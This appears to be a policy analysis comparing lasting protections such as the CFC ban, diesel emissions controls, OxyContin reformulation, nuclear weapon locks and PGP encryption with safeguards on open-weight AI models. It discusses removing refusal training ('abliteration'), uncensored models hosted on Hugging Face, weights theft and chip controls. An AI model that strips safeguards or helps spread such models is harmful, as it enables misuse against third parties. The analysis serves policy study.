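Three of the questions fit into a simple condition. Suppose someone would gain *g* by undoing a protection, at a cost of *c*. Others notice with probability *s* and then impose a penalty *f*. If the holder cares only about these amounts, the protection stays in place when

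*g* < *c* + *s* · *f*.

For example, suppose a factory could save $100,000 by using a banned chemical, but would have to spend $20,000 on equipment to use it and would be fined $400,000 if caught. The factory has a reason to obey only if the chance of getting caught is above 20%. If a substitute becomes cheap enough that the saving, *g*, falls below $20,000, the factory has no reason to cheat even when nobody is watching. The answer to the remaining question, about numbers, determines how many holders have to meet this condition.

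| Protection | Cost to undo | Who would have to defect | Would others notice? | Does the holder want to keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on CFCs | Low for one factory, high for a whole industry | Many factories, or a few over many years | Yes, but it took about five years with CFC-11 | Usually, because substitutes work, though some factories can save money by cheating |
| Unleaded petrol | High, because refineries and filling stations would have to change back | A government and much of its fuel industry | Yes, by testing fuel or air | Mostly, because lead ruins converters |
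| Eradication of smallpox | High, but falling as DNA synthesis gets cheaper | One laboratory or state | An outbreak, yes; secret preparation, perhaps not | Almost everyone does |
| Conversion of weapons uranium | An enrichment plant, or much more once a reactor has used the fuel | One state | Often, through inspections, but a small plant could escape notice | Yes for a state that wants fuel or money, no for one that wants a bomb |

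How many defectors a protective measure can withstand depends on the kind of harm it prevents. Damage to the ozone layer builds up gradually, so the ban can survive some cheating if somebody notices in time. NOAA expects the illegal CFC-11 to add less than 2.5% to atmospheric chlorine from long-lived gases if the reductions in emissions last. A single release of smallpox could start a pandemic, so detecting it afterwards is much less useful, and protection depends on keeping the virus very hard to obtain.

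None of the four protections sustained itself at first. Rich countries paid into a fund, the EPA forced filling stations to sell a fuel that few cars yet needed, the WHO's teams spent a decade searching for cases, and the United States had to buy the Russian uranium. In Arthur's example, the government also has to pay for the first users of B, which costs much less if it starts early.

None of the four protections depends on keeping the basic recipe secret. Chemists know how to make CFCs and leaded petrol, and anyone can read the genetic sequence of smallpox. The protections work by removing demand for the dangerous thing or by controlling a physical object that people can't copy, whereas a published AI model is a file that people can copy. The protection against smallpox is weakening somewhat, because cheaper and more capable DNA-making machines make it easier to get from the published sequence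 to the virus.

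## Protective parts that owners can remove

When a developer releases an open-weight model, the model's dangerous capabilities and safeguards come in the same file, and anyone who downloads it can remove the safeguards. Diesel trucks are similar, because an owner can remove the parts that clean up the engine's pollution. They are a closer comparison than smallpox or weapons-grade uranium, which governments keep away from the public altogether.

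### Diesel trucks

A modern diesel pickup has a filter that traps soot and a catalyst that breaks down nitrogen oxides, gases that damage the lungs and help form smog. The engine's computer manages both parts and turns on a warning light when one fails, so anyone who removes the parts almost always has to change its software too. They usually do this with a file called a delete tune, which also keeps the warning light off. US law forbids removing these controls or selling products for removing them.

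EPA's *Tampered Diesel Pickup Trucks* (2020) estimates that about 557,000 larger pickups, or 15% of those built with emissions controls, had all the controls removed between 2009 and 2019. The agency counted each tune in the sales records of companies it had investigated as one truck, since sellers usually lock a tune to a single vehicle. Confirmed sales accounted for 352,000 trucks, and EPA extrapolated the rest from incomplete records. It had no sales data for 12 other product lines, and it left out trucks whose owners had changed the software but kept the parts. The true number is probably higher, since the figure describes EPA's own cases and, as the agency warned, is not a national estimate.

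In tests, pickups emitted 30 to 300 times as much nitrogen oxide after their emissions controls were removed. The EPA calculated that the altered trucks would pollute the air as much as 9 million extra trucks with working controls.

Some owners wanted to avoid the cost and time of maintaining the controls. Others wanted more power, better fuel economy or a customised truck. About half of the removals happened within the truck's first three years, which suggests that worn-out parts were often not the reason. As with catalytic converters, most of the benefit of the controls went to other people. Refusal training has the same weakness, because someone whose model keeps refusing innocent questions gains by removing the refusals, even if they mean no harm.

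### Action against the sellers

EPA couldn't inspect millions of trucks, so from 2020 to 2023 it concentrated on the companies that made, sold and installed the devices. EPA's *National Enforcement and Compliance Initiative* lists 172 civil cases with $55.5 million in penalties, and 17 criminal cases that led to a total of 54 months in prison.

The penalties were often small compared with the sales. *Trump issues Clean Air Act pardons for diesel mechanics* (Guillén, 2026) reports that a North Carolina seller and his company faced $10 million in fines and penalties over more than 250,000 devices, or about $40 per device. *Enforcement rollback, Trump pardons for diesel ‘defeat devices’ raise pollution concern* (Reichley, 2026) describes a business that charged up to $4,500 a truck to disable the monitoring software remotely and took in $4.3 million in two years. The owner got four months in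 prison and a $25,000 fine, which is about the price of six trucks at the top rate.

Nobody knows how much tampering these cases prevented. EPA (2023) complained to its inspector general that a report on the programme had overlooked "the deterrence achieved", but the achievements it cited included resolved cases and a court order, which don't measure deterrence. The agency would need national tampering rates from before and after the campaign to measure it, and it had none in 2020.

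Inspecting owners' vehicles may work better than bringing cases against sellers. EPA's figures imply that 18.6% of diesel pickups in North Dakota had their emissions controls removed, compared with 1.8% in California, which has long required smog inspections for such trucks. But the agency based its state figures on invoices from only 18 cases, and those cases may have missed the sellers that Californians used.

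Tampering is probably common outside the United States too. ICCT (2025), a study by the International Council on Clean Transportation, used remote sensors to measure the exhaust of heavy-duty vehicles in Alberta, Canada, and found signs of tampering or malfunction in 20% of them. These measurements can't show whether a part was deliberately removed or had broken.

The American campaign didn't last. EPA left the devices off its list of top enforcement priorities for 2024 to 2027, according to *Aftermarket Defeat Devices Removed From EPA's Top Enforcement Priorities List* in SEMA News, which is published by the parts industry's trade body. In January 2026 the Justice Department ordered prosecutors to drop all pending criminal cases over the devices, though civil cases remained possible, according to CBS News' *Justice Dept. kills cases cracking down on auto emissions cheating*. In July President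 Trump pardoned nine people convicted of tampering, including the North Carolina seller. The protection had depended on constant enforcement and never reached lock-in, because mechanics still knew how to remove the controls and many owners still wanted them removed.

Truck makers also built in a reason for owners to keep the controls working. Many diesel engines need a special fluid to break down nitrogen oxides, and the engine's software slows the truck if the fluid runs out. In July 2026 EPA proposed to end this slowdown. NRDC's *Comments on Proposed Rule, Amendments and Nonconformance Penalties for Model Year 2027* (2026), which the environmental group wrote with seven others to oppose the change, estimates that if only 2% of heavy vehicles ran without the fluid, total nitrogen oxide emissions from such vehicles could rise by as much as 38%. If a fraction *f* of trucks each emit *m* times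 as much as the rest, the whole fleet emits

1 + *f*(*m* − 1)

times as much as it would with every truck's controls working. With *f* at 2%, a rise of 38% means that *m* is 20. A few owners can therefore do a lot of damage, but the damage still grows in proportion to their number. With a model that could help someone start an epidemic, one user might be enough.

### A painkiller that was harder to crush

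OxyContin is a prescription opioid that releases its dose over 12 hours. People who misused it crushed the pill to get the whole dose at once. In 2010 its maker, Purdue Pharma, introduced a version that was hard to crush or dissolve, and that August it stopped shipping the old version to pharmacies. By December 2011 the old pills made up 0.6% of OxyContin prescriptions.

The safeguard reduced misuse of OxyContin itself, with self-reported misuse falling by about 40% between 2010 and 2014. Some people found ways to defeat the new pill and shared them online, but the methods probably took too much time for most users.

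Many users changed drugs instead. Alpert, Powell and Pacula (2018), in *Supply-Side Drug Policy in the Presence of Substitutes*, compared American states where OxyContin misuse had been common with states where it had been rare. Before 2010, the levels and trends of heroin deaths were similar in both groups. After the new pill arrived, heroin deaths rose much faster where misuse had been common. For each standard deviation of extra misuse before the change, a state had about 0.5 more heroin deaths per 100,000 people in 2013, a 47% increase over the earlier average.

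Alpert and colleagues extended this pattern to the whole country and estimated that the new pill might explain up to 80% of the threefold rise in heroin deaths between 2010 and 2013. They found no net effect on total overdose deaths. The 80% estimate is less certain than the comparison between states because it assumes that the differences between states reveal the full national effect. Other researchers have objected that heroin use was already rising before 2010. Alpert and colleagues accept that deaths had risen slightly since 2007, but point out that this doesn't explain why the trend changed so sharply in 2010.

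Another research team similarly found that each opioid death the new pill prevented was replaced by a heroin death, according to Axios' *Making opioids harder to abuse led to a spike in heroin overdoses* (2018). The longer-term outcome may have been worse. Powell and Pacula's *The Evolving Consequences of OxyContin Reformulation on Drug Overdoses* (2020) found that the move to illegal markets later contributed to fentanyl deaths and raised the overall overdose rate.

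If one developer makes its safeguards very hard to remove, people who want a model without them may likewise download a different one. A fall in misuse of the protected model would then be weak evidence that total harm had fallen. Researchers would have to count misuse across all available models, as Alpert and colleagues counted deaths from all drugs.

The comparison with OxyContin fails in two ways. People dependent on opioids had a strong reason to find a replacement, while someone who asks a chatbot a dangerous question on impulse may give up after a refusal. Purdue could also replace its product because patients used up the old pills, whereas every copy of an old AI model remains as useful as before when its developer publishes a safer one.

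### Locks on nuclear weapons

Many American nuclear weapons have a lock, called a permissive action link, that is meant to prevent anyone from detonating them without the right code. In 1962 President Kennedy ordered these locks for American weapons in Europe, after members of Congress found some of the weapons on allied aircraft with very few American guards. Engineers placed later versions of the lock deep inside the weapon, and entering too many wrong codes disables the weapon.

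These locks have lasted for more than sixty years, mainly because the government that holds the weapons wants them. A stolen or wrongly used bomb would be a disaster for its owner too. A lock protects less when its custodian is less committed to it. American commanders worried that codes might delay a launch in wartime. Bruce Blair, a former missile officer, claimed that the Air Force set the launch codes of its Minuteman missiles to eight zeros until 1977 to make them easy to remember. The Air Force has denied this.

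A lock is also weaker against someone who holds the weapon and has plenty of time. When the Soviet Union broke up, Ukraine had about 1,900 strategic warheads on its territory, but Moscow controlled the codes. Some analysts thought Ukraine's engineers could have taken control of the weapons within a year or two. Ukraine sent them all to Russia by 1996, in return for security assurances and other benefits.

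The company behind a closed model usually wants to keep its safeguards on, as the American government does with its weapon locks. Some holders of open-weight models want safeguards too. A bank, for example, doesn't want its customer-service chatbot explaining how to make explosives. But refusal training is also supposed to restrain the holder, which a weapon lock does only when the holder is not the owner, as in Ukraine. Even if Ukraine had defeated the locks, it would have controlled no more than 1,900 warheads, while someone who removes a model's refusals can give copies to anyone.

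### Encryption that nobody could recall

Easy copying can also make a protection permanent. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann wrote PGP, a free program that encrypts e-mail so strongly that even governments would struggle to read it. People posted it online, and it soon spread abroad. American export law treated strong encryption as a munition, so federal investigators spent three years considering whether Zimmermann had broken the law, then closed the case in 1996 without charges.

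By then, nobody could have recalled the program. MIT Press had also published its code as a book, because the export rules didn't cover printed books. Volunteers in Europe later scanned the pages of a newer version to rebuild the software.

Companies that sold encryption had to obey the rules. Netscape's web browser used keys of 128 bits in the United States but only 40 bits in the version for most foreign customers. A key of *k* bits has 2^*k* possible values, so the American version had

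2^128 / 2^40 = 2^88

times as many, or about 300 million billion billion. In 1995 a French researcher needed eight days and a network of borrowed computers to find one 40-bit key by trying the possibilities. The government largely gave up the restrictions in 2000, partly because foreign companies could sell strong encryption anyway.

Encryption spread without constant enforcement because its users benefit from it. A shop that switches it off exposes its own customers' card numbers, so the shop wants to keep it on. If one shop in a thousand does switch it off, the other 999 remain protected. By contrast, someone who removes a model's refusals gets a more obedient tool, while other people bear most of the risk.

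The US government, though, saw PGP as a dangerous capability that had spread beyond its control, since criminals and foreign spies could use it too. The export controls are therefore also evidence that governments struggle to contain useful software once it is public. Unlike encryption, which mostly hides what its users do, an AI model can help people attack others.

Strong encryption was slow to come into wide use after PGP made it available. Few people ever encrypted their e-mail with PGP, because it was awkward to use. Most people got strong encryption for their messages only when companies turned it on for them, as WhatsApp did for about a billion users in 2016. In 2015 researchers found that many websites still accepted the weak export versions of encryption, and that an attacker could trick some browsers into using them.

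Encryption can also fail if someone finds a flaw in the mathematics behind it. SIKE, an encryption method based on a scheme from 2011, was a candidate for a US standard meant to resist quantum computers. In 2022 the cryptographers Wouter Castryck and Thomas Decru published an attack that broke its smallest version in about an hour on a single processor core, and SIKE's designers accepted that it was insecure. The attack did little damage because few people relied on SIKE, but a flaw in widely used encryption would be much more serious. In December 2026 the US government and several technology companies were urging a rapid move to newer methods after AI-driven advances in codebreaking.

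Nobody can recall encryption software, but a mathematical discovery can weaken every copy at once. In August 2024, the US standards agency, NIST, published its first general encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers, so people already have a replacement, but they still have to install it on a vast number of devices. Switching also doesn't protect messages that someone has already intercepted and stored, because those copies keep their old encryption.

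### Safety knowledge and its use

Published safety methods are as permanent as published capabilities, even though people can remove a safeguard from a particular copy of a model or leave it out of a new one. Papers on refusal training, data filtering and request monitoring stay in circulation just as model weights do, and anyone with the skills could teach a model to refuse again after its safeguards have been removed. Similarly, engineers still know how to clean diesel exhaust after an owner throws away the catalyst.

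This knowledge doesn't protect anyone from a person who chooses not to use it.

The comparison between AI models and trucks fails most seriously over copying. A mechanic who alters one truck has done nothing to the next, so if each job costs *c*, altering *N* trucks costs

*N* · *c*.

If one person strips a model at a cost of *c* and everyone else downloads the result for *d*, supplying *N* people costs only

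*c* + *N* · *d*.

Removing the protective parts from 10,000 trucks at $4,500 each would cost $45 million. Removing a model's refusals for $200 and sharing the result with 10,000 people costs two cents per person, plus the downloads. If better tamper resistance raised the removal cost to $1 million, that would still be only $100 per person, and a single government or rich group could pay all of it. A higher cost helps because fewer people can afford to be the first to remove the refusals, but once someone shares the modified model, others can use it without paying that cost again.

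Copying also makes enforcement against sellers less useful. A delete tune is software, so buyers could in principle copy it freely, but sellers usually lock it to one truck so that each customer has to pay. EPA therefore had companies to sue and sales records to use as evidence. People who remove safeguards from AI models often give away both their tools and the modified models, so there may be no business to close and no record of who has a copy.

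Easy copying also helps spread safeguards that holders want. Developers have published filter models that check a chatbot's requests and answers, and a small company can use one for little more than the cost of running it. Nobody can withdraw these filters either. The bank with the customer-service chatbot has good reason to use one, but a person planning an attack will leave it off.

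## Which AI protections could last

In other fields, how long a protection lasted depended on how hard it was to undo, how many people would have to defect, whether anyone would notice, and whether the person holding the protected item wanted to keep the protection. Refusal training in a published model does badly on all four when the person holding the model is hostile. The other candidates for lasting protections in AI apply to the chips, the developer's servers, the websites that distribute models, the decision to publish, or the business of companies that sell AI.

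### Advanced chips

Training a leading model takes tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Chips are the closest thing in AI to enriched uranium because, unlike software, they can't be downloaded. Nvidia made about half of the AI chips now installed worldwide, and its chips provide as much as two thirds of the computing power, according to Bruegel's *Stack battles* (2026). Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced AI chips to China.

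Chinese companies responded by renting chips abroad. *Jensen Huang is back* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026) cites an estimate that overseas data centres supply roughly 30% of these companies' AI computing power. On November 16, 2026 the US Commerce Department announced a rule that requires such data centres to have a licence before providing Chinese clients with significant computing power. Tencent warned that its next generation of models could take longer. An analyst thought start-ups such as Moonshot were the most vulnerable, because they would have to rent from their Chinese rivals. Moonshot publishes some of the best open-weight models, so the rule could also slow open release.

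To undo this protection, China would have to make enough good chips itself. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, Nvidia's main Chinese competitor, will produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, mainly because fast memory is scarce. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* projects that even if Huawei doubled its chip output every year, it would produce about 2% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2027, because Nvidia is growing faster.

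The controls also give China a reason to escape them. Experts quoted in Deccan Chronicle's *US Chip Curbs Threaten to Derail China's AI Labs* (2026) expect them to hurt China in the short term but speed up its chipmaking. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year* cites a projection that domestic suppliers would take about half of China's market for high-end AI chips in 2026. Once Chinese developers have rebuilt their software around domestic chips, they will have less reason to return to Nvidia even if Washington eases the controls, and this form of lock-in would make the controls weaker.

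Smuggling is a more immediate weakness. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that restricted Nvidia chips drawing more than 1.5 gigawatts have ended up in China. That is about a million chips if each needs about 1.5 kilowatts, including cooling. Part of the evidence is that the value of servers China records arriving from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan records sending there, because Taiwan lists the first destination and China lists where the goods were made. Servers passing through Indonesia and Malaysia cost around $400,000 each on average, which suggests that many contain AI chips. The gap doesn't measure smuggling exactly, because the same trade category includes ordinary servers, but it shows that outsiders can notice large shipments, though in this case only after the chips had arrived.

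Better training methods weaken the controls even if no chips get through. If the computing needed for a given level of performance halves every nine months, as it did in image recognition, a developer that keeps only a fraction *k* of its computing power reaches that level later by

9 · log₂(1/*k*) months.

Losing 30% of its computing power would delay the developer by about four and a half months, and losing 90% by about two and a half years. Language models may improve at a different rate, but the delay grows slowly as the cut gets deeper. The leading companies benefit from better methods too, so the controls can preserve their lead for much longer. *US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026) relays a CNBC report that the controls, combined with limits on distillation, could widen the gap between leading American and Chinese models through 2027. That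 lead would help mainly where relative capability matters, and much less in biology.

Chip controls also do little about models already in circulation, some of which run on a single chip.

### Unreleased weights

Developers have a stronger incentive to guard the weights of their best models than to maintain any other protection discussed here, because those models cost a great deal to train and would be worth as much to a competitor. But one successful thief or disloyal employee is enough to defeat this protection, and a thief who kept the file private might never be noticed. The lack of any publicly confirmed theft up to December 2025 is therefore only mildly reassuring.

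Even perfect security keeps a capability exclusive only until a rival builds an equivalent model. Suppose thieves have a 10% chance per year of stealing a particular model's weights, and a rival will publish an equivalent after six months. The chance of a theft before then is about 5%, and preventing theft entirely would extend the protection by an average of only five days. If the rival needs five years, the chance of theft rises to 41%, and good security is worth far more. Security and chip controls therefore support each other, because the longer rivals take to catch up, the more protection security can provide.

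Less than five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, Z.ai published a model nearly as good at hacking, without needing to steal anything.

### Websites that host models

The protections discussed so far apply before a model is released. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* describes the platforms that distribute models and the companies that deploy them as the main points of control remaining after release.

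In November 2026, the news site Transformer reported that Hugging Face, the largest of these platforms, had hosted more than 6,500 models in July with labels such as "abliterated" or "uncensored", which mean that someone has removed the safeguards (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*). In 2024 there were about 600 abliterated models, according to Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026). The 6,500 are a tiny part of the roughly 3.3 million public model repositories that Düzgün (2026) scanned in November in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, but most of those repositories don't contain chatbots.

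Stokel-Walker reports that in early October, Hugging Face took down a version of GLM-5.3 whose name advertised it for offensive hacking. The same uploader's other models stayed up, including another GLM-5.3 without its safeguards, which users can download after accepting some conditions. Other people's models advertised for cyberattacks also stayed up. Hugging Face didn't answer questions about why it had removed one and left the rest.

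Its policy, as archived in ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, could support either decision. It restricts content "designed to disrupt, damage, or gain unauthorized access to systems or devices" and content that attempts to generate malicious code. A model without refusals will help with these tasks, but its maker may have designed it for fiction or security research. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing safeguards, told Transformer that it merely "turns a model into an answering machine". Andrew Arditi, whose research made the technique possible, said he felt "a bit torn" about it.

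Removing a model from Hugging Face mainly affects people who want one ready-made. The framework assumes that ordinary users don't modify weights themselves, so they need modified versions to be easy to find. *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (Garcia, May and colleagues, 2026) identified 3,471 original models without safeguards, published on Hugging Face between January 2024 and early March 2026, and 8,164 copies that other people had compressed to run on ordinary computers. Three accounts had produced 52% of the copies. The number of applications built on these models grew when they became easy to install, several months before the number of models surged. A platform that acted against a few busy accounts could therefore make misuse less convenient for many people. The totals are approximate because an AI model sorted the data and nobody checked its work by hand.

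Removing a model from a platform does little more than make it less convenient to get. One of those three accounts, with 936 copies, later disappeared from Hugging Face, but other copies of its files are still in circulation. Popular models are the hardest to remove. One producer's 192 originals led to about 1,800 copies, or more than nine each on average. If a platform has probability *q* of finding and deleting each copy, independently of the others, its chance of deleting all *m* copies is *q*^*m*. With *q* at 90% and ten files to find, that chance is 35%.

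Uploaders can also hide banned models under misleading names. In 2025 another platform, Civitai, banned models that imitate real people, which users had used to make sexual images without consent, and deleted at least 50,000 of them. 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* describes how volunteers copied more than 5,000 of the deleted models to Hugging Face under names like "Test model". They also built a website where people could look up the originals and find the new links. Platforms can easily count models without safeguards today because uploaders label them openly, but uploaders would probably stop doing so under a strict ban. At least one peer-to-peer service already copies open models so that no single company can take them down.

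The unaltered model remains available, and anyone can strip its safeguards again. Garcia and colleagues found that the number of new original stripped models rose from about 89 to 338 a month after Weidmann's tool reduced the job to a single command in late 2025.

### Rules on release

Unlike a platform's policy, a law can apply to every developer in a country. But to last, it has to work even when a developer or country chooses not to follow it.

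The European Union's AI Act exempts open models from some paperwork, unless they are capable enough to pose what the law calls systemic risk. Developers of those models have to evaluate them, test them against attack and report serious incidents, whether or not they publish the weights. Anyone who changes a model enough to significantly alter its systemic risk takes on the duties of a provider. A voluntary Code of Practice explains how to comply. Özcan and colleagues point out that it concentrates on safeguards and documentation before release, because developers can't monitor a published model. A company with European customers has a good reason to follow the Act, but an anonymous uploader or a foreign developer with no business in Europe has much less to lose by ignoring it, and Europeans can still download the model.

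Members of the US Congress had put forward three major proposals on advanced AI by December 4, 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. All three would let the government block dangerous models, and one, the MONITOR Act, would require approval before release. American developers would have to obey, but Chinese developers such as Z.ai and Moonshot could keep publishing their models from China. The best open-weight models are Chinese, so blocking every American release would not affect the strongest freely available model. Congress could also order Hugging Face, an American company, to remove foreign models, but people could still get them from Chinese platforms such as ModelScope.

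China could do more, although Özcan and colleagues found in July 2025 that its rules dealt mostly with content control, intellectual property and users' rights. If China stopped its developers from publishing new models, the lag could nearly double, but only if other countries' developers stayed as far behind as they are now.

Z.ai's two-week delay of GLM-5.3 was voluntary. The framework, which Z.ai helped write, presents the staged release as an example of good practice. Under the framework, developers should also suspend a release that exceeds certain limits, but Z.ai judges its own models, and nothing stops a competitor from publishing a similar model during the delay.

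None of these rules has an equivalent to the Montreal Protocol's trade measures, which penalized countries that stayed outside the treaty. A release rule might last longer if countries that refused it lost access to something they needed, such as chips. The United States currently restricts chip exports to China whether or not Chinese developers publish their weights, so the restrictions give those developers no particular reason to stop publishing.

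### What customers want

Most businesses don't want a chatbot that insults customers or helps them commit crimes. A company that sells one risks damage to its reputation and perhaps a lawsuit, so developers have a commercial reason to make safe behaviour the default. Unlike chip controls and release rules, this protection doesn't need a government to enforce it. It also holds up well if one business installs a model without safeguards, because competitors have no reason to do the same.

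This demand seems to shape what most people use. Garcia and colleagues found 1,643 applications on GitHub, the main site for sharing code, that used or recommended models without safeguards. Özcan and colleagues report that GitHub counted nearly 150,000 generative AI projects in 2024 alone. The first count is about 1% of the second, though their methods and periods differed.

Some customers also pay for models without safeguards. SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models* describes a company that sells access to altered versions of models such as GLM-5.3, mainly for security testing. Another company paid a hobbyist to make a model without refusals, and volunteers then repackaged it 73 times. Some buyers are defenders whose legitimate requests other models refuse, so developers could shrink this market if their models refused fewer of these requests.

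Commercial demand does not restrain hostile users. Garcia and colleagues classed 411 of the 1,643 applications as explicitly malicious, meaning people had built them for purposes such as hacking or fraud. Someone who wants that kind of tool gains from removing the safeguards and, on a private machine, has little chance of getting caught. Safe defaults still reduce accidents and impulsive misuse, and they could last as long as customers prefer reliable products.

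The table applies the four questions to each of these protections, and to safeguards built into the weights and defences outside the model, such as software patches and DNA screening.

| Protection | Cost to undo | Who would have to defect | Would others notice? | Does the holder want to keep it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chip controls | Very high for domestic production, lower for smuggling | Many smugglers, or one state with a chip industry | Large shipments, often late | Washington does; Chinese developers and some sellers don't |
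| Security of unreleased weights | High for a thief; for a rival, the cost of training | One thief, insider or rival | A rival's release, yes; a theft, perhaps not | Yes, strongly |
| Removal by hosting platforms | Close to nothing | One uploader or another host | Yes, while uploaders label their models | Partly |
| Rules on release | Low for a developer outside their reach | One capable developer or country | Yes, at once | Varies by developer |
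| Customers' demand for reliable models | High for a business, nothing for a private user | Most buyers, for the default to change | In public products, yes; on private machines, no | Most businesses do; hostile users don't |
| Durable safeguards in the weights | Low so far | One skilled holder | Only if the holder shares the result | Some holders do; hostile ones don't |
| Outside defences | High for an installed patch, low for a DNA supplier that stops screening | Each unpatched organisation exposes mainly itself; one DNA supplier may be enough | Often, through scans and audits | Usually, though it costs money |
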